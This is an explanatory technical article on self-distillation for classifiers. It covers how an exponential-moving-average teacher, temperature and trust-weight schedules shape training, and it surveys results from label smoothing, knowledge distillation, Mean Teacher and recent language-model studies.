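# Self-distillation with an exponential-moving-average teacher: how temperature and trust schedules shape a classifier's training

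## Labels, soft targets and distillation

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, for instance a photograph to "cat", "dog" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks trained on labeled examples, where the label is the class that somebody has given as the right answer. In self-distillation, the network learns partly from these labels and partly from the predictions of another version of itself, the teacher. One popular teacher is a copy of the network whose weights are an exponential moving average (EMA) of the network's own weights over training. This average lags slightly behind the current weights and smooths out their fluctuations.

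*Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (Wu, Wang and Chen, 2023) presents ADR, a training method built around an exponential-moving-average teacher. As training goes on, ADR softens the teacher's predictions less and gives them more weight relative to the label. The method is designed for adversarial training, where a network learns from images that an attacker has altered slightly to make it fail.

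### From logits to a gradient

For each input the network outputs one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, written z(k) for class k, and they can take any value. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σⱼ exp(z(j))

Softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one, which makes it positive, and dividing by the sum, which makes the results add up to 1. Logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and −1 for truck give probabilities of 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 10 to all three would leave the probabilities the same. The largest probability is the network's confidence in its answer.

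Training also needs a target, a distribution q(k) over the same classes, and a measure of how badly p matches it. The usual measure is cross-entropy:

loss = −Σₖ q(k) log p(k)

A hard label puts probability 1 on the given class c and 0 on all others, so the loss reduces to −log p(c). In the example, the loss is 0.13 if the label is cat and 5.1 if the label is truck.

Gradient descent lowers the loss by changing the weights, and the signal reaches the weights through the logits. Putting the softmax into the loss, and using the fact that q adds up to 1, gives −Σ q(k) z(k) + log Σ exp(z(j)). The derivative with respect to one logit is then very simple:

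∂loss/∂z(k) = p(k) − q(k)

This gradient is the network's probability minus the target's. Descent moves against the gradient, so training raises a logit when its probability is below the target, lowers it when its probability is above, and stops only when p equals q. With the label cat, the gradients in the example are −0.124 for cat, +0.118 for dog and +0.006 for truck, so training raises the cat logit, lowers the dog logit and barely changes the truck logit.

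### Why a hard label keeps raising confidence

The network in the example already predicts the right class, but the gradient is not zero and never will be. Softmax cannot output exactly 1 for finite logits, so p(c) − 1 stays negative however confident the network becomes. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), which introduced label smoothing, shows that finite logits can approach the best possible fit to a hard label but never reach it.

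Making the logits larger can lower the loss without changing the prediction. Doubling them from 4, 2 and −1 to 8, 4 and −2 still gives cat, but raises its probability to 0.982 and cuts the loss from 0.13 to 0.018. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) proved in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* that scaling up the logits never changes the predicted class and never lowers its probability. Once an example is classified correctly, training can therefore keep reducing the loss by enlarging the logits, with no gain in accuracy. They also found that the average size of an image classifier's logits kept growing during training, both on the kind of images it was learning from and on unfamiliar kinds. *Class Adaptive Network Calibration* (2022) describes the same effect geometrically, as predictions drifting towards the corners of the space of probabilities even after the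 classification error has reached zero.

Training past zero error can improve a classifier even while its loss on held-out data gets worse. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied linear classifiers on data that a straight boundary can separate perfectly. The weights grow without limit, but their direction converges, very slowly, to the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, saw something similar in a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the network was overfitting as measured by test loss, while its test error fell from 29% to 27%.

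A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 are correct. Guo and colleagues found that a small five-layer network from the 1990s was close to calibrated on CIFAR-100, while a modern 110-layer network was more accurate but much too confident. They linked the overconfidence to larger capacity and weaker regularisation, but did not claim to have established the cause.

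### Label smoothing

The obvious remedy is a target that the network can actually reach. A soft target spreads probability over several classes, and label smoothing is the simplest way to make one. It takes a small share ε away from the label and divides it equally among all K classes:

q(k) = (1 − ε) × label(k) + ε/K

Label smoothing can be read as keeping the label most of the time and, with probability ε, replacing it with a class drawn at random. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and ε = 0.1, the right class gets a target of 0.9001 and each of the others gets 0.0001. The gradient is zero when the right class's logit exceeds each of the others by log(0.9001/0.0001), about 9.1. If the lead grows larger, the gradient changes sign and lowers the model's confidence. Label smoothing reduced the error by only about 0.2 percentage points.

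Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, analysed linear classifiers trained with any penalty of this family. Each example has one finite best logit, and training gathers the logits around it instead of driving them to infinity. On normally distributed data, the weights then point along Fisher's linear discriminant, the direction that separates the classes most relative to their spread, rather than the direction with the widest margin. Smoothing can therefore change a classifier's predictions as well as its confidence, though the proof covers linear models and not deep networks.

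Label smoothing treats every example alike. For a photograph of a cat, it assigns dog and truck the same small probability, although the cat may look rather like a dog and nothing like a truck. *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (2025) notes that practitioners still use it in leading models because it is simple. Improving on it requires soft targets that depend on the image, and a source for those targets.

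### Knowledge distillation

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, took the soft targets from another network. They wanted to compress a large model, or an average of many models, into a small one that behaves similarly and takes less compute to run. The large model is the teacher, and the small one, the student, trains on the teacher's probabilities.

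The probabilities a classifier gives to the wrong classes are useful because their ratios record which classes resemble each other, and for which pictures. A good classifier gives a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than its chance of being a carrot. Because probabilities near zero barely affect the cross-entropy, Hinton and colleagues divided the logits by a temperature before the softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and makes the small probabilities large enough to matter. They trained the student at the same temperature, then set it back to 1 after training.

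"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" first tests the method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A large network, trained with heavy regularisation on images shifted by up to two pixels, made 67 test errors. A smaller network with no regularisation made 146, but only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets at temperature 20, even though it never saw a shifted image. In another experiment, every 3 was removed from the student's training data. After its bias against that class was corrected, the student misclassified only 14 of the 1,010 test images of a 3. The correction was tuned on the test set, so this result is optimistic, but the student could only have learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

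The result also held on a larger speech-recognition problem. An ensemble of ten networks classified 61.1% of short sound frames correctly, compared with 58.9% for a single network. A student distilled from the ensemble reached 60.8%, keeping more than 80% of the ensemble's improvement.

Hinton and colleagues trained the student on a weighted average of two cross-entropies, one with the teacher's soft target and one with the hard label. This usually worked best with a much smaller weight on the label. The label helps because a small student cannot match its teacher exactly, and it is better for its mistakes to lean towards the right answer.

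### When the teacher is the same network

Distillation does not require a larger teacher. In self-distillation, teacher and student share an architecture, so the purpose cannot be compression. Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) found in *Born-Again Neural Networks* that such students outperformed their teachers on image and language tasks. Their best image models reached error rates of 3.5% on the ten-class CIFAR-10 and 15.5% on CIFAR-100. Having each student teach the next brought further gains that soon levelled off.

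Zhang and Sabuncu (2020), in *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, proposed the reading that their title announces. The teacher does what smoothing does, but decides for each example how much probability to move and where to put it. A network can supply itself with such a teacher in several ways:

- **An earlier finished model.** Furlanello and colleagues trained a network to the end, then started an identical one from scratch with the finished network as its teacher.
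- **Last epoch's model.** Kim, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets*, used the network as it stood one epoch, or full pass through the training data, earlier.
- **Averaged predictions.** Laine and Aila (2016), in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, kept a running average of the network's past predictions on each training example.
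- **Averaged weights.** Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, averaged the weights instead, so that the teacher is a complete network and can make a prediction for any input.

Corn and Weinshall (2026), in *VISTA*, also describe methods that take the teacher from the current epoch, for example by using a network's deeper layers to teach its shallower ones. Their own teacher combines saved versions of the network, giving more weight to those that correctly classify validation examples that better versions get wrong.

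*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) compares three teachers for a language model. A frozen copy of the starting model kept training stable but gave worse results because it never improved. Using the student as its own teacher made training diverge, because small random fluctuations fed back on themselves. A teacher with averaged weights avoided this instability and gave the best final performance.

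The usual reason for training a network on its own predictions is distrust of the labels. Some labels are overconfident. In adversarial training, as Wu and colleagues point out, the label belongs to the clean image, but the network must match it with full certainty on a distorted one. Other labels are wrong. In *Self-Adaptive Training*, Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020) randomised 40% of the labels in an image dataset, leaving 60% reliable, yet at its peak the network's predictions on the training images matched the true classes 80% of the time. Still other labels come from weak supervisors, which *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Ouali, Hudelot and Tami, 2020) takes to include cheap annotators, rules of thumb and other classifiers. In all these cases the network may have learned a pattern that is better than the individual labels, but it may equally have learned its own mistakes.

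### The target and its notation

All these methods fit, exactly or nearly, into one formula. Write t(k) for the teacher's softened prediction, which is the softmax of the teacher's logits after dividing them by the temperature τ. The target for the student is then

q(k) = λ × t(k) + (1 − λ) × label(k)

where λ is the trust weight, the share of the target that comes from the teacher. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training, and at λ = 1 the label plays no direct part. A teacher that gives every class the same probability turns the formula into label smoothing with ε = λ, as Kim and colleagues observe.

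The gradient on each logit is still the student's probability minus the target's. Suppose the teacher gives the cat photograph probabilities of 0.70 for cat, 0.28 for dog and 0.02 for truck, and λ is 0.5. The target becomes 0.85, 0.14 and 0.01. The student from the earlier example predicts 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006, so its gradients are +0.026, −0.022 and −0.004. Training now lowers the student's confidence in cat and moves most of the difference to dog. Because softmax never outputs exactly zero, any target that includes the teacher's probabilities has a finite optimum, but that optimum moves if the teacher follows the student.

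Because cross-entropy is linear in the target, mixing the targets in this way is the same as averaging two losses, but only if the student's softmax stays at temperature 1. Wu and colleagues, like Zhang and Sabuncu, soften only the teacher's outputs. Hinton and colleagues softened both the teacher's and the student's, and had to multiply the soft loss by the square of the temperature to make up for its smaller gradients.

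Three quantities in the recipe can change during training. The decay γ is the share of the old teacher that survives each update of the running average, the temperature τ sets how flat the teacher's predictions are, and the trust weight λ sets how much they count. In ADR, τ falls and λ rises. These are the letters that Wu and colleagues use, and other papers differ, sometimes giving the same letter opposite meanings. The letter α causes the most confusion:

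| Work | Letter | Meaning in that work | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarvainen and Valpola | α | share of the old averaged weights kept at each update | γ |
| Laine and Aila | α | share of the old averaged predictions kept at each epoch | a decay like γ, but on predictions |
| Laine and Aila | z | predictions after the softmax | p, not logits |
| Kim and colleagues | α | weight on the teacher | λ |
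| Kim and colleagues | γ | probability of being wrong | 1 − p(c) |
| Zhang and Sabuncu | α | weight on the label | 1 − λ |
| Huang and colleagues | α | weight on the label in their simplest version; share of the stored target kept in the final one | 1 − λ; a decay on targets |
| Corn and Weinshall | β | weight on the teacher | λ |
| Corn and Weinshall | τ | threshold for discarding saved versions of the network | none |
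| Hinton and colleagues | T | temperature | τ |
| Beck and colleagues | λ | number of input dimensions divided by number of examples | none |

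## The teacher as a running average of the student's weights

An EMA teacher starts as an exact copy of the student. After each step of gradient descent, every weight in the teacher moves a small way towards the student's current value:

teacher ← γ × teacher + (1 − γ) × student

Gradient descent never changes the teacher directly. The teacher requires one more forward pass per batch, to get its predictions, and storage for a second set of weights. *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* (Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx, 2024) puts the storage at about 90 MB for ResNet-50, a common image classifier with 23.7 million weights.

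### Unrolling the update

Substituting the rule into itself shows what the teacher contains. After t steps it is

teacher(t) = γᵗ × student(0) + (1 − γ) × Σᵢ₌₁ᵗ γᵗ⁻ⁱ × student(i)

The teacher is a weighted average of every student so far, with coefficients that add up to 1. The newest student has a coefficient of 1 − γ, and each step further back multiplies the coefficient by γ. The usual measure of the average's memory is 1/(1 − γ) steps, after which a student's coefficient has shrunk to about 37% of its first value. Students older than that still make up about 37% of the total.

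The first term, γᵗ × student(0), is the share of the random starting weights that remains. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images, which makes 391 steps an epoch in batches of 128:

| γ | Memory in steps | Memory in epochs | Starting weights left after 1 epoch | After 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.26 | 2% | 0% |
| 0.995 | 200 | 0.5 | 14% | 0% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2.6 | 68% | 2% |
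| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 26 | 96% | 68% |

A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so a teacher whose average is 14% starting weights does not make predictions that are 14% random. Still, at γ = 0.999 the teacher is mostly untrained for the whole first epoch. One remedy is to begin with a low decay, as Morales-Brotons and colleagues do by using the smaller of γ and (t + 1)/(t + 10) at update t. The average then has a memory of (t + 10)/9 updates, roughly a ninth of the training so far, until the decay reaches γ. After ten updates, the starting weights make up only about 0.001% of the average.

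Some implementations update the teacher less often than every step. Morales-Brotons and colleagues updated it every 16 steps and found no difference from updating it every step. Comparing their decay with other work requires converting it to a per-step value. A decay of 0.984 every 16 steps is equivalent to 0.984^(1/16), or about 0.999, every step.

### Lag and noise

Equivalently, each update moves the teacher by (1 − γ) × (student − teacher). Patsenker, Li and Kluger (2023), in *Exponential weight averaging as damped harmonic motion*, picture the teacher as a particle that a damped spring pulls towards the student. If the student moved steadily in one direction, the teacher would trail it by γ/(1 − γ) steps, which is 199 steps at γ = 0.995 and 999 at γ = 0.999. The lag does the most harm early in training, when a student from two epochs ago is much worse than the current one.

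In return the teacher is less noisy. Each batch gives only a rough estimate of the gradient, so the student's weights keep jittering even when they are close to a minimum. If the jitter were independent from one step to the next, averaging would cut its variance to (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) of the original, or 1/399 at γ = 0.995. Real jitter persists, because each step starts where the last one ended. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*, worked out the exact figure for the simplest case, a single weight in a bowl-shaped loss of curvature d, with learning rate η and random noise in the gradient. Write b = 1 − ηd for the share of a displacement that survives one step. Then

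variance of teacher / variance of student = (1 − γ)(1 + γb) / ((1 + γ)(1 − γb))

In a steep direction with b = 0.9, a teacher with γ = 0.995 keeps only 4.5% of the student's variance. In a flat direction with b = 0.999 it keeps 83%, because a displacement there lasts about 1,000 steps, longer than the teacher's 200-step averaging window. Raising γ to 0.999 lowers these shares to 0.9% and 50%.

If the student's average position is away from the loss minimum, averaging its weights does not correct the offset. Hu and colleagues prove this for a loss that rises more gently on one side of its minimum than on the other. Noise keeps the student, on average, on the gentle side, and the teacher settles at that average position. Their proof covers an average that does not affect training, but in self-distillation the student also learns from the teacher, which changes the student's path.

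*Understanding SGD with Exponential Moving Average* (2025) finds the same trade-off in linear regression. A smaller γ more quickly removes the error left over from the starting point, though this advantage fades in long runs, while a larger γ reduces the error from noise. Both results support raising γ during training.

### Batch-normalisation statistics

Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which subtracts the mean from each activation and divides by the standard deviation. During training these statistics come from the current batch, and at test time the network uses stored running averages. The teacher's averaged weights produce slightly different activations from the student's, so the student's stored statistics are slightly inaccurate for the teacher.

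The teacher can get its batch-normalization statistics in three ways. It can use the current batch's statistics, but then its prediction for one image depends on the other images in the batch. It can keep a moving average of the student's statistics, as Morales-Brotons and colleagues do. Or the training code can run the training set through the teacher and recompute the statistics exactly, which takes too much compute to do often.

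Morales-Brotons and colleagues kept five averages of one ResNet-18 as it trained on CIFAR-100, with memories from 500 to 8,000 steps. The averages with the longest memories failed when they used averaged batch-normalisation statistics. Recomputing the statistics after each epoch restored their accuracy, so the averaged weights were fine, and longer memories then tended to do better. They suggest a shorter memory for a teacher that has to make predictions throughout training. At γ = 0.995 the memory is 200 steps, well below the range where they saw failures. Networks without batch normalisation, including most transformers, do not have this problem.

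### Is the average a better model than the student?

Morales-Brotons and colleagues also compared finished models, using an average that had no effect on the student's training. They chose the stopping epoch on held-out data and recomputed the batch-normalisation statistics. On CIFAR-100, the average raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 77.63% to 78.55% and a wider network's from 81.07% to 82.72%. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 66.03% to 67.97%. The average was also better calibrated. In a separate run on CIFAR-100, the typical gap between ResNet-18's confidence and its accuracy fell from 11.75 to 9.46 percentage points. Calibration matters for a teacher because its probabilities become the student's targets.

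The average's advantage over the student changed during training. On CIFAR-100 the average was ahead of the student throughout and already good after a few epochs. Its accuracy peaked at epoch 150, while the learning rate was still fairly high, then declined until it matched the student's as the learning rate approached zero. With 40% of the labels wrong, the pattern was stronger. The average reached 65.15% at epoch 100, then fell to 55.5% as the student memorised the wrong labels and the average followed it.

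Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025), in *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, found much the same on seven tasks ranging from translation to medical imaging. Averaged models reached a target score in 78% of the steps that the plain optimiser needed, but the gain was small by the end of training. They attribute this to the falling learning rate, which also reduces noise and so leaves little for averaging to remove. The best averaging window was about 1% of the run. For 200 epochs of 391 steps, that is about 780 steps, or roughly a γ between 0.997 and 0.999.

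Corn and Weinshall found no gain from averaging on CIFAR-100. A ResNet-18 averaged with γ = 0.999 scored 78.32%, against 78.66% without averaging, with run-to-run errors of 0.14 and 0.11 points. Their settings left averaging little room to help. They trained in batches of 32, so the average's memory was less than two thirds of an epoch, and they lowered the learning rate towards zero on a cosine schedule. Morales-Brotons and colleagues used a memory of up to eight times as many steps. Corn and Weinshall's plain network was also slightly better than the averaged ResNet-18 in the earlier study, so there was less to gain.

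Their test is weak evidence against an EMA teacher because it concerns the finished model. A teacher is used during training, when the learning rate is higher and the studies that tracked the gap found it largest. A second result in the same experiment is more concerning. Corn and Weinshall's own method, which combines the predictions of saved versions of the network, scored 80.25%. When they instead combined the saved networks' weights in the same proportions and pulled the current model towards the result, the score was only 76.60%. Versions from distant epochs can be quite different networks, and a mixture of their weights may not behave like any of them, though an EMA with a short memory mostly mixes versions that are close together in training.

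The averaged weights sometimes keep their advantage to the end of training. Hu and colleagues lowered the learning rate of a large diffusion model, a type of image generator, a hundredfold over 40,000 steps. In all five runs, the averaged weights, with γ = 0.9999, still produced better images than the student's. In one run, averaging lowered FID, a distance between generated and real images, from 9.49 to 9.12. Researchers also disagree on whether averaging can replace learning-rate decay. Ajroldi and colleagues found that replacing decay with averaging gave worse results on nearly every task, whereas *Anytime Pretraining* (2026) describes a setting in which averaging without any decay phase performs about as well as the usual cosine schedule.

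Morales-Brotons and colleagues copied the average back into the student at regular intervals and found no benefit, because a few noisy training steps undid the improvement. Using the average as a teacher instead applies its advantage at every step.

### Mean Teacher

Tarvainen and Valpola introduced the EMA teacher for semi-supervised learning, in which only a few training images have labels. They started from the Π model, which sees each image twice with different random noise and learns to give the same prediction both times, using the first prediction as the target for the second. These targets may be wrong, and if they are weighted too heavily, the network keeps its existing predictions instead of learning from the labels. Tarvainen and Valpola call this confirmation bias, and they used the EMA teacher to provide more accurate targets.

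Laine and Aila's averaged predictions were already better targets, but each one changes only once per epoch, so the targets are slow to reflect what the network has learned, especially on larger datasets. Averaging the weights instead lets the teacher improve after every step. It also improves the network's inner layers as well as its final output.

The student's loss is the cross-entropy with the label, for images that have one, plus a weighted mean squared difference between the student's and the teacher's probabilities. The weight grows from zero early in training. The student and teacher see the same image with different noise, including random shifts of the image and dropout, which switches off random units in the network.

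Tarvainen and Valpola tested the method on SVHN, a dataset of 73,257 training photographs of house-number digits. They used a 13-layer network and hid most of the labels. Test errors in per cent were:

| Images with labels | Labels only | Π model | Mean Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 27.77 | 9.69 | 4.35 |
| 500 | 16.88 | 6.83 | 4.18 |
| 1,000 | 12.32 | 4.95 | 3.95 |
| All 73,257 | 2.75 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

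All of these models, including the Π model, were evaluated with averaged weights, so the gap between the last two columns comes from teaching with the average, not from averaging at test time. A better teacher improves the student, which in turn improves the teacher.

The gap between the two methods disappears when every label is available, and their training curves are nearly identical. On CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 labels, the error was 5.94% for Mean Teacher, 6.06% for the Π model and 5.82% for training on the labels alone, differences within the noise. The teacher adds little when the labels are correct, so any gain from an EMA teacher on a fully labelled dataset must come from something else, such as labels that do not fit the images or soft targets that limit overconfidence.

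In at least one comparison, changing the architecture reduced error more than the EMA teacher did. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, the EMA teacher lowered the Π model's error from 13.20% to 12.31%, and then replacing the 13-layer network with a 26-layer residual network lowered it further to 6.28%.

#### Scheduling the decay

On SVHN with few labels, Tarvainen and Valpola set γ to 0.99 for the first 40,000 steps and to 0.999 afterwards, which lengthens the memory from 100 steps to 1,000. The student improves rapidly early in training, so the teacher should drop old, inaccurate weights quickly. Later the student improves slowly, and a longer memory removes more noise. The schedule helped runs with 250 labels converge reliably. Good values of γ spanned roughly a factor of ten, and results worsened quickly outside that range.

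The other experiments used quite different values. The residual network on CIFAR-10 used γ = 0.97 with 1,000 labels and 0.99 with 4,000, and the ImageNet model used 0.9997. These correspond to memories of about 33, 100 and 3,300 steps, so a decay that works on one dataset is only a starting point for tuning on another.

During the same 40,000 steps, the weight on the teacher's predictions also rose from zero. This ramp-up protects the student from a teacher that is still inaccurate, but Tarvainen and Valpola found it unnecessary in one experiment. They gave the network two output layers, one to learn from the labels and the other to match the teacher, and penalized differences between the two sets of logits. A weak penalty gave poor results, since the label output then learned too little from the teacher. A moderate penalty worked well without any ramp-up, probably because a bad teacher could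 then disturb the label output only indirectly. They still used a short ramp-up of five epochs in their larger experiments.

### Live and frozen teachers

The two extreme values of γ show what the average is for. At γ = 0 the teacher is the current student, a live teacher. If both see the same input and the temperature is 1, then the teacher's probabilities t equal the student's p. The target becomes λp + (1 − λ) × label, and the gradient on the logits is

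p − q = (1 − λ)(p − label)

The teacher's part of the gradient has vanished, leaving ordinary training on hard labels with the gradient scaled by 1 − λ. At λ = 1 the student stops learning. This depends on treating the target as a constant. If gradients flowed through the target, the teacher term would become the entropy of the student's predictions, and training could lower it by making the student more confident.

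A live teacher can still add something if its predictions differ from the student's for another reason, such as the noise in the Π model or a temperature other than 1. For language models, the difference often comes from extra information in the teacher's prompt. But the loss is then low whenever teacher and student agree, even if both are wrong. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a language model that learned from its own majority answers to mathematics problems. With a live teacher, the loss and gradient reached exactly zero within five steps, but every answer ran to the length limit without giving a usable solution. Accuracy was 0.0%, compared with 72.1% when the teacher was a frozen copy of the model.

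At γ = 1 the teacher never changes. This is useless for a classifier that starts from random weights, because the teacher's predictions carry almost no information about the classes. A frozen teacher makes sense only when the starting model already performs well, as in fine-tuning a language model.

Researchers have compared frozen, live and EMA teachers during fine-tuning. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (January 2026) found that the EMA teacher did better than the other two. Only the teacher's prompt included a worked example of the task. The student wrote an answer and learned to match the probabilities the teacher gave to each word of it.

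Live teachers also did badly in later studies. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that a live teacher reached 18.8% on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, compared with 53.9% for a frozen one. On a medical task, the live teacher reached 50.0% and the frozen one 56.8%.

They disagree about whether an EMA teacher beats a frozen one. In the tests that went against it, the student's share of each update was between 1% and 5%, which is a γ of 0.99 to 0.95 and a memory of only 20 to 100 steps:

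- *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that a teacher with γ = 0.95 shortened a reasoning model's answers and hurt its accuracy more than a frozen teacher did. The proposed cause is a feedback loop, in which a more confident student makes a more confident teacher, which makes the student more confident again.
- *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) tried to carry a model's safe behaviour from some languages over to others. The frozen teacher gave the best balance. At γ = 0.99 general ability suffered, and at γ = 0.95 both safety and general ability collapsed.
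- *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) found that teachers with γ of 0.98 and 0.95 became unstable late in training, while a frozen teacher grew out of date. Copying the student into the teacher at intervals, and freezing it in between, raised the average score on five benchmarks from 71.88% with a frozen teacher to 72.94%.

*D-OPSD* (2026), which fine-tunes diffusion models, got its best results from an EMA teacher with γ = 0.9999, which gives a memory of 10,000 steps. A frozen teacher also worked well, but a live one collapsed.

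The length of the memory explains part of this disagreement but probably not all of it, because *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* used EMA rates in the same range as the studies that found harm. The task seems to matter too. A model that already behaves safely in English has the ability that the multilingual study wants to spread, so any change to the teacher risks losing it. A model learning a new skill soon surpasses its frozen copy, which then limits further learning. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this line of work, similarly argues that frozen weights limit how far the student can improve, while a teacher that changes as fast as the student no longer keeps it from drifting. It also notes that no one has systematically compared ways of updating a language-model teacher while holding the teacher's extra information fixed.

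## What temperature does to the teacher's predictions

Written out in full, with v(k) for the teacher's logits to keep them apart from the student's z(k), the teacher's softened prediction is

t(k) = exp(v(k)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(v(j)/τ)

Suppose the teacher's logits for a photograph of a cat are 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for truck. Its predictions at different temperatures are:

| τ | Cat | Dog | Truck | Gap between dog and truck |
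|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.101 |
| 2 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.155 |
| 5 | 0.472 | 0.316 | 0.212 | 0.104 |
| 10 | 0.402 | 0.329 | 0.269 | 0.060 |
| 100 | 0.340 | 0.333 | 0.327 | 0.007 |

The ratio of the probabilities of classes i and j is exp((v(i) − v(j))/τ), which is their ratio at τ = 1 raised to the power 1/τ. At τ = 1 the teacher's probability for cat is 7.4 times its probability for dog, and at τ = 2 it is 2.7 times, the square root of 7.4. Changing τ never changes the order of the classes. Doubling every logit has the same effect as halving τ, so a temperature is high or low only in relation to the size of the logits.

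### The two limits

As τ grows, every class approaches the same probability, 1/K for K classes. At high temperatures the prediction is approximately

t(k) ≈ 1/K + (v(k) − average logit) / (Kτ)

so the differences between classes shrink in proportion to 1/τ. In the limit, the mixed target becomes label smoothing, which Wu and colleagues and Zhang and Sabuncu both treat as this special case.

As τ approaches 0, the teacher puts all its probability on its top class. If that class is correct, the teacher's prediction is the same as the label. If it is wrong, the target gives that class a weight of λ.

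### What survives flattening

Flattening preserves the order of the wrong classes, which can differ between two pictures of the same class. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a good classifier gives one handwritten 2 a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and gives another 2 the reverse, because the first looks more like a 3 and the second more like a 7. At τ = 5, ignoring the other seven digits, these probabilities become about 0.06 and 0.015, which are large enough to train on. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) suggests that probability shared between classes may also mean that an image lies close to the boundary between them.

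Frank and Davis (2026), in *A Unified Revisit of Temperature in Classification-Based Knowledge Distillation*, tested whether such small differences matter by distilling image classifiers without labels at nine temperatures from 1 to 40. At τ = 10 the teachers' predictions looked almost uniform, and the probabilities of the least likely classes differed by less than 0.0001. To remove the ranking, Frank and Davis replaced the predictions with label smoothing of about the same entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is) in one test, and in another they kept the top few probabilities and shuffled the rest. The students did worse with label smoothing, so even the tiny differences were useful.

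The ranking helps only if the teacher has learned a good one. Frank and Davis mostly used teachers trained on ImageNet and then on the target dataset. The longer these teachers trained on the target dataset, the more probability they gave their top class and the more evenly they spread the rest, and the worse their students became. For teachers trained from scratch, τ = 1 often worked best. Frank and Davis think these teachers had not learned any useful relationships between classes. The same problem may affect self-distillation with an EMA teacher, which also usually starts from random weights.

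Zhang and Sabuncu also trained their teacher from scratch, but found that flattening its predictions helped. With a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 and no label in the target, a single student trained at a higher temperature beat the best result from ten rounds of distillation at τ = 1. The gain levelled off after about τ = 2.5. Their result probably differs from Frank and Davis's because Frank and Davis applied the temperature to both networks, while Zhang and Sabuncu applied it only to the teacher.

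### One temperature or two

In classic distillation, both networks' logits are divided by τ during training. The gradient on each of the student's logits is then

(1/τ) × (student's softened probability − teacher's softened probability)

At any temperature, this is zero when the student's logits equal the teacher's, apart from a constant added to all of them. The student therefore learns to match the teacher's logits. If it matches them perfectly, it is exactly as confident as its teacher when τ returns to 1 after training.

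Temperature still affects which errors training corrects most strongly. Suppose the student's logits for the cat photograph are 3, 2 and 1, so cat is 1 too low, dog is right and truck is 1 too high. At τ = 1 the gradients are −0.20 for cat, +0.13 for dog and +0.07 for truck. Training corrects the truck logit only weakly because truck's probability is small, and it moves the dog logit even though that was already right. At τ = 10 the gradients are −0.0035, +0.0003 and +0.0031. These are nearly proportional to the errors in the logits, but much smaller than at τ = 1.

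The gradients shrink roughly as 1/τ². One factor of 1/τ comes from differentiating through the division by τ, and the other arises because flattening brings the two distributions closer together. Hinton and colleagues therefore multiplied the soft loss by τ². After that correction, the gradients at τ = 10 are −0.35, +0.03 and +0.31. As τ grows, they approach (z(k) − v(k))/K, provided each network's logits average zero, and distillation amounts to minimising the squared difference between the logits.

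Matching every logit is not always desirable. Hinton and colleagues point out that the teacher's training barely constrains its very negative logits, so those logits may be mostly noise, though they may also hold useful information. In their experiments on handwritten digits, students with at least 300 units in each of two layers did about equally well at all temperatures above 8. Students with only 30 units per layer did best at temperatures between 2.5 and 4, probably because they were too small to copy everything. Noise in the small logits could also explain why Frank and Davis found τ = 1 best for teachers trained from scratch.

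In ADR, Wu and colleagues soften only the teacher's predictions. The gradient is then the student's ordinary probability minus the teacher's softened one, with no factor of 1/τ to correct for. It is zero when the student's logits equal the teacher's logits divided by τ, so at τ = 2 the student learns logits of 2, 1 and 0 for the cat photograph. Its confidence in cat is then 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the unsoftened teacher.

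Softening only the teacher therefore lowers the student's confidence directly. Even when the student is identical to its teacher, the gradients at τ = 2 are +0.20 for cat, −0.13 for dog and −0.07 for truck. An EMA teacher is nearly a copy of the student, so it loses confidence too, and only the label's share of the target stops both from drifting towards a uniform prediction.

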